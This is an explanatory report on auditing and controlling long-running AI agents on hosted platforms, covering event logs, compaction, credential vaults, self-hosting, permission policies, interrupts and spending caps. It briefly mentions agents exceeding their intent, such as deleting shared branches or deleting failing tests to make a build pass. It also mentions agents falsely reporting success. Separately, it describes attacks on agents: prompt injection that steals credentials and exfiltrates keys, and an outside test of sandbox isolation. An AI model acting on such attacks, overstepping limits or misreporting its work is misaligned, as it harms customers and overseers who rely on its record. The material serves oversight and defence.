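# Overseeing and auditing long-running AI agents on provider-hosted platforms

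## What a hosted agent session is and what it stores

A hosted agent session is one run of an AI agent on a platform operated by an outside company, called the provider. An agent here is a language model with instructions and tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. The customer is the organisation that configures the agent and starts its sessions. The platform stores a history of what happens during each session, and anyone who later wants to know what the agent did will usually start with that history.

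Customers used to build all of this themselves. When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, a developer sent a prompt and got back a completion. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that to build an agent, the developer had to write a loop that prompted the model for its next step, ran the tool, returned the result to the model and repeated, and then find somewhere to run that loop for hours.

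Anthropic began offering to run the agent loop for customers on 8 April 2026 (*Agenti Claude gestiti*, 2026, the Italian page of the launch announcement), with the public beta of Claude Managed Agents. The English version, *Claude Managed Agents*, promised sessions that work on their own for hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* reports that these sessions at first ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure. OpenAI opened the public beta of a similar service, the Agents API, on 10 September 2026. It gives customers the same machinery that powers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

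### One night's work

Suppose a company's software build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and tests it, breaks at eleven in the evening. The company cannot release anything until the build is fixed, and it has set up an agent to attempt the repair overnight. This is an ordinary job for an agent. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds first among the work that agents now do unattended. Yang's *Managed Agents tutorial* (2026) takes developers through a miniature version, in which an agent repairs a small calculator program with two planted bugs.

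Weeks earlier, the customer defined the agent (its model, standing instructions and tools) and the environment (where the agent's commands will run and which parts of the network they can reach). Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests allowing a build-repair agent to reach perhaps just two hosts: the git host, where the source code lives, and the package registry, from which the build downloads its libraries. The customer can reuse both definitions. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines a session as a running instance of an agent within an environment, performing a specific task, so tonight's repair and tomorrow's are separate sessions.

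At eleven the customer's monitoring program creates the session and sends it the message "The tests are failing, make them pass." The message becomes an event, an entry about the session that has a type and usually a timestamp. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run the tests itself. Instead it produces a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file, search the web or use an outside service. The harness, the program that repeatedly calls the model, passes the request to the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the code. The tests run there and fail. The harness adds the error output to the session as another event and calls the model again. With the error now in its input, the model produces a tool call to edit a file. Yang's agent repeats this loop for about thirty seconds. On a real build, where a single test run may take twenty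 minutes, an agent can keep going until morning.

Some tool calls can wait for a person's approval. *Build an SRE incident response agent with Claude Managed Agents* (Bhat, 2026) describes a similar case in which an alert fires at 3 a.m. and the agent finds the cause, proposes a code change and waits for human approval before merging it. Suppose the build agent works under the same rule. At ten past four it writes a closing message saying that all tests pass and the fix is ready for review, and the session goes idle.

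The platform stores the session's event history, the files the agent produced, and a checkpoint of the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the checkpoint preserves the whole filesystem and the installed packages. An engineer can request the full event history through the provider's API or open the session in a browser. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes the browser viewer, which shows a timeline, a transcript, and the raw events in the order the server sent them.

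An idle session does not necessarily mean that the agent fixed the problem. On Anthropic's platform, a session goes idle with the same stated reason whether the agent finished its turn or somebody interrupted it, and only the interrupt event earlier in the history distinguishes the two cases. OpenAI warns customers that an idle session may not have succeeded, and that a completed turn does not guarantee that every tool succeeded. Yang tells developers not to rely on the agent's own report and has every assertion run a second time, but he requests that second run by sending another message to the same agent in the same session. An independent check would run the tests on a machine that the agent has never used.

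### A log outside the harness

*Scaling Managed Agents*, an essay on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes how the platform keeps its record. The first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session's history into a single container, a self-contained package of software that runs in isolation from other software. When the container failed, the session was lost. Failures were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. Opening a shell inside the container to investigate was impractical, because the container often held users' data.

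The later design separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session becomes an append-only log, meaning that new entries go on the end and old ones stay unchanged, and it is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. As the harness works, it writes each event to the log by calling `emitEvent(id, event)`. If the harness crashes halfway through the build repair, the platform starts a new one with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness has no record of the build, so it calls `getSession(id)` to retrieve the event log and resumes from the last event.

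Recovery from a sandbox crash works differently. The harness treats the sandbox as one more tool, which takes a name and an input and returns a string: `execute(name, input) → string`. If the container dies, the harness catches the failure as a tool error and passes it to the model. If the model retries, the platform can set up a new container from a standard recipe.

This affects reviewers, meaning anyone who examines a session's record, in ways the essay does not spell out. A replacement container may lack edits that the agent made in the old one and that appear in the log. The essay also does not specify whether the harness logs a tool call before or after sending it to the sandbox. If a crash happens between these two steps, the agent could have pushed a change to the git host without leaving a complete entry, or the restarted harness could repeat a command that had already run. A gap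 or duplicate in the log around a crash is therefore worth checking against the git host's records.

Keeping the log outside the sandbox helps an auditor in one way. The agent's commands run inside the sandbox, so an agent that has gone wrong, or that an attacker has taken over through text planted in a file, cannot directly reach the log of its own actions. Anthropic makes this argument explicitly for credentials, which it also keeps outside the sandbox. Applying it to the log is an inference from the same design.

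Anthropic reports that the redesign lets sessions survive crashes and makes it easier for customers to connect the agent to their own networks. The model can also start work before any container exists, which cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60 percent and the wait in the slowest cases by over 90 percent. These benefits suggest that auditing was not the reason for the redesign.

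### What the model has in view

The log is useful for more than recovery because a model can take in only a limited amount of text per call. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it whatever it needs each time. A night of test output can easily exceed the window.

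The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of what the model sees with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents the feature for developers who run their own loop, describes how it worked in May 2026. When the input passes a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default and can be set as low as 50,000, the system has the model summarise the conversation so far. It puts the summary in a special block, continues from there, and drops all messages before the block from later requests. The default instruction is to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and a developer can replace it entirely. The Managed Agents harness has built-in compaction that presumably works similarly, though its threshold may differ. A harness can also trim, removing selected material such as old tool results without summarising it.

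Whoever or whatever compacts an agent's conversation has to guess what the agent will need later. Suppose a user writes "leave the payment module alone" at eleven o'clock. By three, the harness has compacted the conversation into a summary that omits this instruction, and the agent edits the payment module. A reviewer who reads the full log will see both the instruction and the edit, and may conclude that the agent disregarded the instruction, when it was no longer in the model's input. Stricter wording would not have helped, but a rule enforced outside the model or a better summarising instruction might have.

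Anthropic states the distinction in a heading, "The session is not Claude's context window". The log keeps the full events after compaction removes them from the model's view, and the harness can call `getEvents()` to fetch any stretch of them by position, such as the few events before a particular action. However, the events are recovered only if something fetches them, and the harness may also rearrange or filter events before passing them to the model. To judge a decision, a reviewer needs to know what was in the context window at the time, but the log alone holds only the events from which the harness built that window.

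Anthropic's event catalogue includes an event for the compaction of a conversation. OpenAI's Agents API also compacts automatically as a session nears its limit. OpenAI's underlying model interface carries the compacted state forward in an encrypted item, which OpenAI says is not meant for people to interpret. If the Agents API uses the same kind of item, a customer can learn that compaction happened but cannot read what was kept.

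### What an audit needs from the record

A harness that restarts after a crash needs only enough history to continue, but an auditor has to establish what happened, who was responsible and whether the record can be trusted. The audit may happen months later, and someone may want it to reach a different conclusion. Five tests separate a record that supports an audit from one that only lets the harness resume. They are working definitions, not taken from an audit standard.

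*Completeness* means that the record contains every action the agent took and the information it acted on, or at least marks what is missing. In June 2026, Anthropic described the session as a log of "every model call, tool call, and result" from which a whole run can be reconstructed at any point. The claim comes from an article promoting Anthropic's product, and the company's own documentation qualifies it. In Anthropic's *Reference*, as it stood at the end of November 2026, the event for the model's reasoning signals progress but doesn't include the reasoning. Content that company policy withholds appears as an empty placeholder, and the text fragments streamed to a live viewer never enter the history. OpenAI separates live events from saved items, which are the messages and tool calls that a customer can retrieve later, and says that saved items recover completed work but not every intermediate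 event. The design itself also limits completeness. If a tool returns a string, the log can hold the command and the string, but it shows the command's other effects inside the sandbox only if the command printed something about them.

A record can list every action and still lack *attribution*, the ability to trace an action to the agent, the version of its configuration and the person who started or approved it. Yang's code specifies the exact version of the agent when it creates a session, which is good practice. Approvals are harder to attribute. To approve a waiting tool call, the customer's application sends back the call's identifier with the value "allow", and one of Anthropic's samples does this automatically for every pending call. From those two values alone, a reviewer could not tell whether an engineer had read the proposed change or a script had approved it automatically.

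*Integrity* means that the record is still what the platform originally wrote, and that a reader can show this to someone who doubts it. "Append-only" describes how the software adds to the log, but it does not by itself stop the operator of the underlying database from altering an entry. An outsider also cannot tell from the label whether the log really is append-only. Even an unaltered entry can be false, for example if the agent wrote "all tests pass" when that was not true.

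*Availability* means that the people who need the record can get it in a form they can read while it still matters. Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Yang advises archiving a finished session, which keeps its event history "for audit", instead of deleting it. OpenAI's customers can also delete sessions. Only Developers and Admins can open Anthropic's session viewer, so a compliance officer with neither role needs a colleague to export the events.

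The last test, the *means to act*, is whether someone reading the record can stop the agent, or undo its work, in time to help. On Anthropic's platform, an interrupt cuts off a model response at once but can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. If an engineer sees a destructive command in the live stream, her interrupt may take effect only after the command has finished. Limits that the customer set before the run do not depend on how quickly she reacts. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building limits into the system, which is that nobody can check every step of an unattended agent.

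### Who has a stake in the record

The provider wants the history to restart sessions, find faults and support product features. For example, Anthropic offers a scheduled process called dreaming, which reads past sessions and extracts patterns to improve later ones. The customer wants to know what its agent did to its code and has to answer for the result. The hosting arrangement determines which of them holds the record. Help Net Security points out that until November 2026, a customer of Managed Agents could host the sandbox, while Anthropic kept the record of what each agent did.

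A reviewer may work for either of them, or for neither. An outside reviewer sees only what the holder of the record hands over, and the holder may be the party under review. The record's completeness and integrity matter most in that situation, because the reviewer cannot log in and compare what they received with the stored record.

A session can also affect people who have no account on the platform and may not know that the session took place. The overnight repair may have pulled in a faulty library that breaks the software for its users, flooded a volunteer-run package registry with requests, or printed a customer list from a test database into a tool result, which is now stored in the event history. These people's interests can conflict, since a customer whose address is in the log would like the provider to delete it, but a user whose data the faulty release destroyed needs the same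 log kept.

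## Choosing where the agent runs and who holds the record

In the overnight build repair, the provider ran the harness and the sandbox and stored the event history. A customer can take over some or all of these jobs. With a self-hosted sandbox, the agent's commands run on the customer's machines, while the provider still runs the harness and keeps the event history. With a self-hosted platform, the customer runs the harness, the sandbox and the event database, and only requests to the model leave its network.

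Both options are called "self-hosted", and Vonk (2026) warns in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that the term means little until customers know which parts they would host. Anthropic offers all three arrangements, so its platform is convenient for comparing them.

### Moving only the sandbox

Anthropic released self-hosted sandboxes in public beta in May 2026. The launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says that files and repositories stay inside the customer's network.

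Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which the customer runs a program called a worker on its own machine. When the monitoring program creates the build-repair session, Anthropic puts the session in a queue. The worker claims it and downloads the agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and memory stores (notes that carry over between sessions). The model, which still runs on Anthropic's side, sends a request to run the tests, and the worker runs them locally and posts the output back. The worker needs only outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to Anthropic. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue without failing, so if the worker crashed at ten in the evening, the customer could find in the morning that the repair never started.

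The repository as a whole stays on the network, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model needs them to choose its next step. When the agent opens a source file, the file's text therefore leaves the network as a tool result and becomes part of the event history.

The customer gains a direct view of the machine and can log effects of a command that the event history may omit, such as which processes started, which files changed and which addresses the processes contacted.

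In exchange, the customer takes on the security work listed in Anthropic's *Security model*, including securing the sandbox image (the template from which each sandbox starts), restricting outgoing traffic, and isolating tools from one another. Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and could not detect a malicious package inside it. If the customer doesn't restrict outgoing traffic, a compromised tool can contact any host on the internet.

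A customer can attach a memory store as read-only, which stops the agent from changing the copy that Anthropic keeps. But a shell command can still change the local copy in the sandbox, and later tool calls in that session will read the changed text. A reviewer who consults Anthropic's copy may therefore see different notes from the ones the agent used.

### Moving the whole platform

The self-hosted platform entered private beta on 12 November 2026, and customers request access through their Anthropic account team. The customer runs the Managed Agents server, the workers, and a PostgreSQL database that holds the event history. According to Vonk, the programming interface stays the same, so an existing agent doesn't need rewriting.

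The model stays where it is, and the harness sends each request to a destination the customer picks. Anthropic lists itself, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry, and the customer's own gateway (a server through which all the requests pass) as options. Whoever runs the model still receives everything the harness puts in the context window, including any source code or personal data. Although Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention it, a gateway that saved every request in full would also let a reviewer see exactly what was in the context window when the model made a decision, which the event history alone does not show.

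### The other providers

OpenAI's Agents API can use a hosted or self-hosted sandbox. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a program that the customer runs, which connects outward to OpenAI, receives commands and returns results. This program works much like Anthropic's worker. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a self-hosted platform is the Agents SDK, a software library. *Sandbox Agents* explains that with the SDK, the customer's own application runs the harness.

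Google runs agents in managed Linux sandboxes. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* appears to leave network access off until the customer lists the allowed hosts. Amazon sells agent hosting through Bedrock AgentCore, and Microsoft through Foundry. A customer that runs Anthropic's self-hosted platform can also use either company only to host the model.

The table shows who operates each part. "Confirm" marks a point to check in the provider's current documentation or settle in the contract, and doesn't mean the feature is missing. The last column mostly follows from who runs each part, since whoever runs the harness can stop calling the model and whoever runs the sandbox can shut the sandbox down.

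| Arrangement | Harness | Sandbox | Event history | Credentials | Outgoing network | Who can watch or stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fully hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's vault and proxy | Anthropic, under the customer's rules | Both |
| Anthropic, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic's vault for MCP tools; customer for keys in the sandbox | Customer's firewall | Both; only the customer sees inside the sandbox |
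| Anthropic, self-hosted platform (private beta) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer's firewall | Customer; the model host sees each request and could refuse it |
| OpenAI Agents API, hosted sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's vault and proxy | OpenAI, under the customer's rules | Both |
| OpenAI Agents API, self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI | Customer | OpenAI | OpenAI's vault for MCP connections that OpenAI makes; customer for the rest | Customer | Both; only the customer sees inside the sandbox |
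| OpenAI Agents SDK | Customer | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Customer; confirm what OpenAI sees |
| Google Managed Agents API | Confirm | Google | Confirm | Confirm | Google, under the customer's list of hosts | Confirm |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore; Microsoft Foundry | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The build-repair agent needs a credential to push its fix to the git host. In Anthropic's first design, credentials sat in the same container as the code that the agent wrote and ran. An attacker could steal them through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent would read. The instructions only had to get the model to look at its own environment. Anthropic explains that the attacker could then use the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to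 them.

A stolen git token would also damage the audit. The thief could push code from any computer, so the session's event history would not record the push. The git host's log would show it, possibly under the agent's name.

Giving each token narrow permissions limits the harm. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation but doesn't rely on it, because the protection depends on the model being able to do little with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Its main defence is to keep tokens out of the sandbox, in a separate store called a vault. The vault holds tokens for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. When the agent calls such a tool, the call goes first to a proxy, a program between the agent and the service. The proxy finds the matching token in the vault, attaches it and forwards the call. Neither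 the sandbox nor the harness receives the token.

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and expect a key in an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the machine can read. For these, a second Anthropic announcement, also titled *New in Claude Managed Agents*, describes putting a placeholder in the sandbox's variable. Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key at the network boundary, on requests to domains the customer has approved. OpenAI offers the same substitution in its hosted sandboxes. The substitution works only if the program sends the variable's value unchanged. A program that uses the key to compute a signature would sign with the placeholder, so OpenAI advises customers to keep such keys in their own application.

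The list of approved domains is an important part of this protection. In its interface reference, Anthropic also describes an unrestricted setting that supplies the secret to any host the environment can reach. If the environment also has open internet access, an attacker who controls the agent could presumably have the real key sent to their own server.

For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start, and connects the token to the local copy so that the agent can push without handling it. The engineering essay doesn't specify where the token is stored afterwards, but a customer can check in a test session whether any file in the sandbox contains it.

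These protections have gaps. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic limits the proxy's protection to MCP tools and "supported API calls", and recommends checking any other service before the agent goes live. Self-hosting the sandbox can remove part of the protection. OpenAI doesn't supply environment-variable secrets to self-hosted sandboxes, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* listed them as not yet supported there. A customer who self-hosts for security may therefore have to put real keys back in the sandbox or find another proxy. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes for this purpose, has a firewall that adds credentials at the network boundary.

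A vault also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential it never sees. An attacker who controls the build agent could still make it push bad code through the proxy. But the push would pass through the session, so a reviewer could look for the tool call in the event history.

The two providers also differ in how they handle replacing a leaked key. On Anthropic's platform, running sessions pick up a new environment-variable key on their next call. On OpenAI's, an existing sandbox keeps using the old credential, so the customer has to create a new session. OpenAI adds that deleting a credential from the vault does not revoke the original token or stop a running session. After a leak, the customer also needs to revoke the token at the service that issued it.

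A self-hosted sandbox adds another secret, the key the worker uses to identify itself. Anthropic's key lets its holder collect work from one environment's queue and send results back to sessions. A thief could presumably return false tool results, which the event history would record as the sandbox's output. Anthropic can detect unusual usage but cannot know that the key leaked, so the customer has to revoke it. Revocation takes effect on the worker's next call. OpenAI acknowledges that code written by the agent can read OpenAI's equivalent key, but says the key can only be used to connect environments.

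### What an outside test found

Most of this description comes from the companies that sell the platforms. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) independently examined Anthropic's hosted sandbox from the inside during the April beta.

The isolation held in every test Pluto Security describes. Anthropic runs the sandbox on gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests before they reach the real operating system. The agent had full administrator rights inside the sandbox, which Pluto Security judged deliberate because gVisor forms the boundary. Attempts to reach the internet without going through Anthropic's proxy failed, as did an attempt to reach the internal address where cloud machines can fetch information about themselves and an attempt to use one sandbox's network token from another.

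The main flaw was information disclosure. Every sandbox held a signed token for the network proxy, and any program inside could read it. Nobody could forge the token, but it named the customer's organisation and the session and listed every host the sandbox could contact. An attacker who had taken over the agent could learn from this list where to send stolen data. Pluto Security suggests using an opaque token instead, a random string that the proxy can look up but that carries no information itself.

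Pluto Security had allowed a single host, but the token's list included six more, among them an outside error-reporting service and one of Anthropic's staging servers. None of the six appeared in the configuration that Anthropic's API returned. The platform probably needs some of these connections to operate, but a customer who had certified that its agent could reach only one host would have been wrong.

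The remaining weakness was the default settings. An agent created from the quickstart instructions had all eight built-in tools, ran them without asking for approval, and could reach the whole internet. Customers can fix this by disabling tools and limiting network access. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes also allow outgoing connections by default.

Pluto Security reported its findings to Anthropic. The test covered only one provider's sandbox and took place seven months before the self-hosted platform appeared, so its good results don't apply to OpenAI's or Google's sandboxes, or to a customer's own servers. Anyone relying on the list of allowed hosts should retest it on the current version.

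### The case for leaving it with the provider

Isolation of this kind takes specialists to build and constant work to maintain. A provider can fix a hole in a hosted sandbox for every customer at once, whereas each self-hosting customer has to fix its own. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, which covers a related coding product, recommends provider hosting for most enterprises and tells those who decline to plan for engineering staff to own setup and maintenance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it charges for hosted sessions, but the long list of duties in its security documentation suggests that the advice is sound for a customer without a platform team.

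A provider-held record is also more convincing when the customer's own conduct is in question. Suppose an agent destroys a client's data and the client suspects that the software firm has edited the log. The firm's staff cannot rewrite entries if Anthropic holds the event history, whereas the firm's database administrator might be able to on the self-hosted platform. The firm can still delete an entire hosted session, however, and a provider-held record doesn't offer this protection if the dispute is with the provider.

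Misuse detection is another argument for provider hosting. An attacker can divide an operation into many requests that each look harmless, and a company that sees requests from many sessions is more likely to notice the pattern. But customers can't assume this protection is active. Pluto Security found no evidence of a separate safety classifier monitoring its sessions, although Anthropic could have run one without documenting it.

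Detection also no longer requires the provider to keep the transcripts. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened in beta on 23 November 2026. Automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across requests, while the full transcripts go to storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Anthropic receives information about the monitoring but cannot read the prompts and responses. When the system flags something, the customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. This weakens the detection argument for provider hosting, though the customer has to do the investigating.

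### The case for taking it over

The clearest gain from a self-hosted platform is custody of the event history. The customer can search its own event database without waiting for an export or depending on the provider's viewer, and the provider cannot delete the history or withhold it. A self-hosted sandbox doesn't offer this, because the provider still stores the history.

Self-hosting also changes who can see the agent's network traffic. In Anthropic's hosted sandbox, the proxy decrypts and re-encrypts outgoing traffic, so Anthropic can see what the agent sends, including any key written directly into a request. In either self-hosted arrangement, the traffic crosses the customer's own network, where the customer's security team can see it and compare the agent's connections with everything else the team monitors.

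Some customers must control where their data is stored. OpenAI supports data residency for the Agents API only in the United States and does not offer zero data retention for it, even with a self-hosted sandbox. A customer that must keep its session records in Europe therefore cannot meet that requirement by hosting the sandbox there. Anthropic's self-hosted platform stores the event history in the customer's database, so the customer chooses its location, but model requests still go to whichever company runs the model.

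A customer that self-hosts has to run and patch the server, the database and the workers, and is responsible for any mistakes in the firewall rules. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that self-hosting customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. This is second-hand, so applicants should check the beta's terms, but an eight-hour deadline would require someone on call at night and at weekends.

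Anthropic's MCP tunnels are a lighter option for a customer that wants a self-hosted sandbox only so its agent can reach an internal system. They let an agent in the hosted sandbox use tools inside the customer's network through a small gateway that makes one outgoing connection. When Anthropic announced the tunnels, they were a research preview with access on request.

### A hospital and a small software firm

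Suppose a hospital in the United States wants an agent to match the night's referral letters to patient records. It can't currently use the self-hosted platform for this job, even though the event history would stay in the hospital's own database. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, no form of Managed Agents qualifies for the company's arrangements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The self-hosted platform qualifies for zero data retention, unlike the other forms, but this exception doesn't extend to HIPAA.

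The hospital can instead write its own harness and call the model through the Messages API, Anthropic's standard interface for model requests. It needs a signed business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires for outside companies that handle patient data, and it may use only eligible features. Shell and file-editing tools that run on the hospital's machines qualify, but Anthropic's hosted code execution and its MCP connector do not. Automatic compaction doesn't qualify either, so the hospital's developers would have to write the summarising step themselves and test that it doesn't drop details such as a patient's allergy.

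This is the most expensive choice, since the hospital has to build and maintain what Managed Agents would have supplied. The hospital would also hold the only detailed record of what its agent did, so a copy should go to a team that neither runs nor configures the agent. The hospital could still use a hosted agent for work that involves no patient data, such as repairing its website's build, provided the test database doesn't contain real patients' data.

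Full provider hosting suits a twelve-person software firm whose build breaks at night. Its code is valuable but contains no health records, and nobody is on call. The Decoder reported Anthropic's launch price as $0.08 per session hour on top of the usual charge for tokens. At that price, an eight-hour session costs 64 cents a night, or about $234 a year, before tokens. Paying an engineer to patch a self-hosted server for a few hours could cost more.

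The firm should replace the default settings before the first run. It can limit the network to the git host and the package registry, use a git token that works for one repository only, and require approval before a merge. It should also check whether any client contract forbids sending source code to third parties. If one does, a self-hosted sandbox would not solve the problem, because the agent would still send Anthropic every file it opened. The self-hosted platform would also send that text to whichever company runs the model. The firm would need the client's permission or would have to keep the agent away from that client's code.

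## Setting limits and approvals before an unattended run

The software firm's build agent works while its engineers sleep, so most of their control over it comes from what they decide before the session starts. A sensible order is to decide the task first, then the tools, the network hosts, the credentials, the permission policy, the spending cap, the schedule, and the person on call. The early choices make some actions impossible for the agent, which leaves fewer that need to be stopped by denying approval or interrupting the run.

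### From the task to the person on call

A vague task can lead an agent to take actions the user didn't intend. Anthropic's engineering essay about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The build agent's message, "The tests are failing, make them pass", has a similar weakness, because deleting the failing tests would satisfy it. A better message names the branch to repair and forbids changes to the tests. Compaction can drop such an instruction during the night, so the remaining limits shouldn't depend on it.

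The repair needs a shell and file-editing tools but probably not web search. Disabling a tool is a stronger limit than requiring approval for it, because the server refuses requests for tools the session doesn't have without consulting any policy.

Customers need to choose the network setting deliberately because the default varies. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the API start with unrestricted networking, while those set up in Claude Studio start with limited networking. Anthropic recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance. In this mode, the customer names the allowed hosts and can separately allow package managers and MCP servers. These settings control which hosts the agent can contact, but not what it does there. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of notes on Anthropic's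 documentation, points out that allowing package managers also opens GitHub, which accepts uploads. An attacker who controlled the agent could push the customer's files there.

If the git host supports it, the firm can issue a git token that lets the agent push to a working branch but not merge into the main one. The git host then enforces this limit whatever happens in the session.

Some of these choices are hard to correct once an unattended run has started. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that a customer can change a session's tools and permission policies only while the session is idle, and can't change its model or system prompt at all. A customer also can't add a spending cap to a session that started without one.

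The person on call needs an account or key that can interrupt the session, the authority to revoke the git token, and an alert that will wake them. When a session pauses for input, Anthropic can send a webhook, an automatic message to the customer's software.

### One tool call under three policies

When the build agent requests `rm -rf /workspace/reports`, which deletes a folder of old test reports, the shell tool's permission policy determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three such policies.

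Under `always_allow`, the command runs at once. This is the default for the built-in tools.

Under `always_ask`, the tool call appears as an event and the session goes idle, with `requires_action` as the reason and the ID of the waiting call. The session then waits indefinitely for a response. If nobody responds until eight, the firm gets two and a half hours of work and six and a half hours of waiting. The wait shouldn't add to the hourly charge, because Anthropic bills only while at least one thread is running. The engineer can allow the call, or deny it with an explanation that the agent receives as the tool's result. MCP tools have this policy by default, so a tool newly added to an MCP server doesn't run without approval.

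Under `auto`, the server evaluates each call using the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the customer has requested. Anthropic uses this deletion command as its example of a call that the server classifies as high-risk. The command doesn't run, the agent receives an error, and the session continues. The engineer can't override the refusal. The command would have run immediately if the server had classified it as safe. If the server had reached no conclusion, the session would have waited as it does under `always_ask`, so a session using `auto` can still stall overnight.

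The server treats the customer's messages as evidence of what the customer wants, and can allow a call on that basis that it would otherwise refuse. It doesn't treat tool results or web pages this way. Anthropic warns customers who pass on messages from untrusted end users that the server will treat those as evidence of intent too. A monitoring program that pastes the failing test's output into its opening message would presumably create the same problem, since an attacker could plant text in that output. Letting the agent run the tests and read the output as a tool result is safer.

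None of these policies covers custom tools, which run in the customer's own application. That application has to decide whether to carry out each call.

An agent can start what Anthropic calls a workflow run, in which a program the agent wrote directs background work, sometimes across several threads. A tool call from such a run can wait for approval while the rest of the session keeps working, so the session doesn't report that it is idle. An alert that depends only on the idle event would miss the waiting call, which expires if the run ends first. The customer's software should therefore react to the tool call event itself.

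### What an interrupt and a spending cap stop

Running tool calls can delay an interrupt. Until the interrupt takes effect, the session stays in the running state and the interrupt event has no recorded processing time. According to Anthropic's *Events*, an interrupt reaches every active thread unless the sender names one, in which case the others keep running.

It does not end workflow runs. The customer has to wait for a run to finish or send a message asking the agent to stop it, which works only if the agent being stopped cooperates. Archiving the session might end the run, or the platform might reject the request.

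Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap for a session, with costs calculated at public prices for model tokens, web searches ($10 per thousand), and running time. The platform compares the total with the cap before each model request. A request that begins just under the cap runs to completion, so a session capped at 50 cents might stop at 53. With several threads, the session can exceed the cap by up to one request per thread.

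| What is under way | After an interrupt | When the session reaches its cap |
|---|---|---|
| A model response | Stops at once | Finishes |
| A command in the sandbox | May delay the interrupt; test whether it finishes | Presumably finishes, and the platform records the result |
| Other threads | Stop, unless the interrupt names a single thread | Pause before their next model request |
| A workflow run | Doesn't end, and may keep running | Pauses, and resumes if the customer raises or removes the cap |
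| A process that a command left running in the sandbox | Test | Test |
| A push, message or deletion on an outside system | Stands | Stands |

A customer can run the tests in the table with a harmless command that adds the time to a file every second. If the file keeps growing after the interrupt, the command is still running, and a harmful command could likewise continue to do damage.

Avilla (2026) warns in *Budgets* that without a spending cap, a coding agent can retry an unreliable test until morning, and the customer learns of it from the invoice. But a spending cap is a poor way to limit running time. A test that hangs uses no tokens, so at eight cents an hour, a $20 cap would let it run for 250 hours. To limit the time, the firm can have its monitoring program send an interrupt at a fixed time. The cap also doesn't cover money spent elsewhere, such as on a cloud server that the agent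 rents with the firm's credentials.

A session that has reached its cap still accepts approvals for calls that were already waiting, so an approval could presumably still start a command. Raising or removing the cap restarts the paused work without further instruction, so an engineer who only wants to find out what happened should leave the cap unchanged.

On OpenAI's Agents API, the customer's application can cancel a turn. The customer can test whether this also stops a command that is already running by cancelling a turn while a harmless command runs. OpenAI also reports when a session requires action, such as returning a function's result, connecting an environment, or approving the agent's access to a website.

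### Sessions that start on a schedule

The firm's monitoring program starts a repair when the build breaks. Other sessions start on a schedule. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describes how a customer stores an agent, an environment, an opening message and a timetable together as a deployment. Its example is a compliance scan that runs every Friday at 8 p.m. in New York. If the scan needs an approval at 8:20, the person who could give it may not look until Monday. A nightly job with the same problem could leave a new stalled session every morning, because each run starts its own session and the old ones don't time out.

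The deployment's spending cap applies to each run separately. A $20 cap on a nightly job therefore allows up to about $600 over thirty nights.

A deployment also keeps the version of the agent it was set up with, even after the customer changes the agent. If an engineer tightens the permission policy but doesn't move the deployment to the new version, the next run will use the old policy. Pausing the deployment stops future scheduled runs but not a session already in progress, which has to be interrupted separately. Colleagues can still start runs by hand during the pause.

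A scheduled run can also fail to start without anyone noticing. If a rate limit prevents a session from starting, Anthropic records the failure and waits for the next scheduled time. It also doesn't make up runs missed during a pause. The customer should set one alert for failed runs and another for expected sessions that don't appear. The second alert should allow for the random delay of up to nine minutes that the platform adds to start times.

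### Whether people catch dangerous requests

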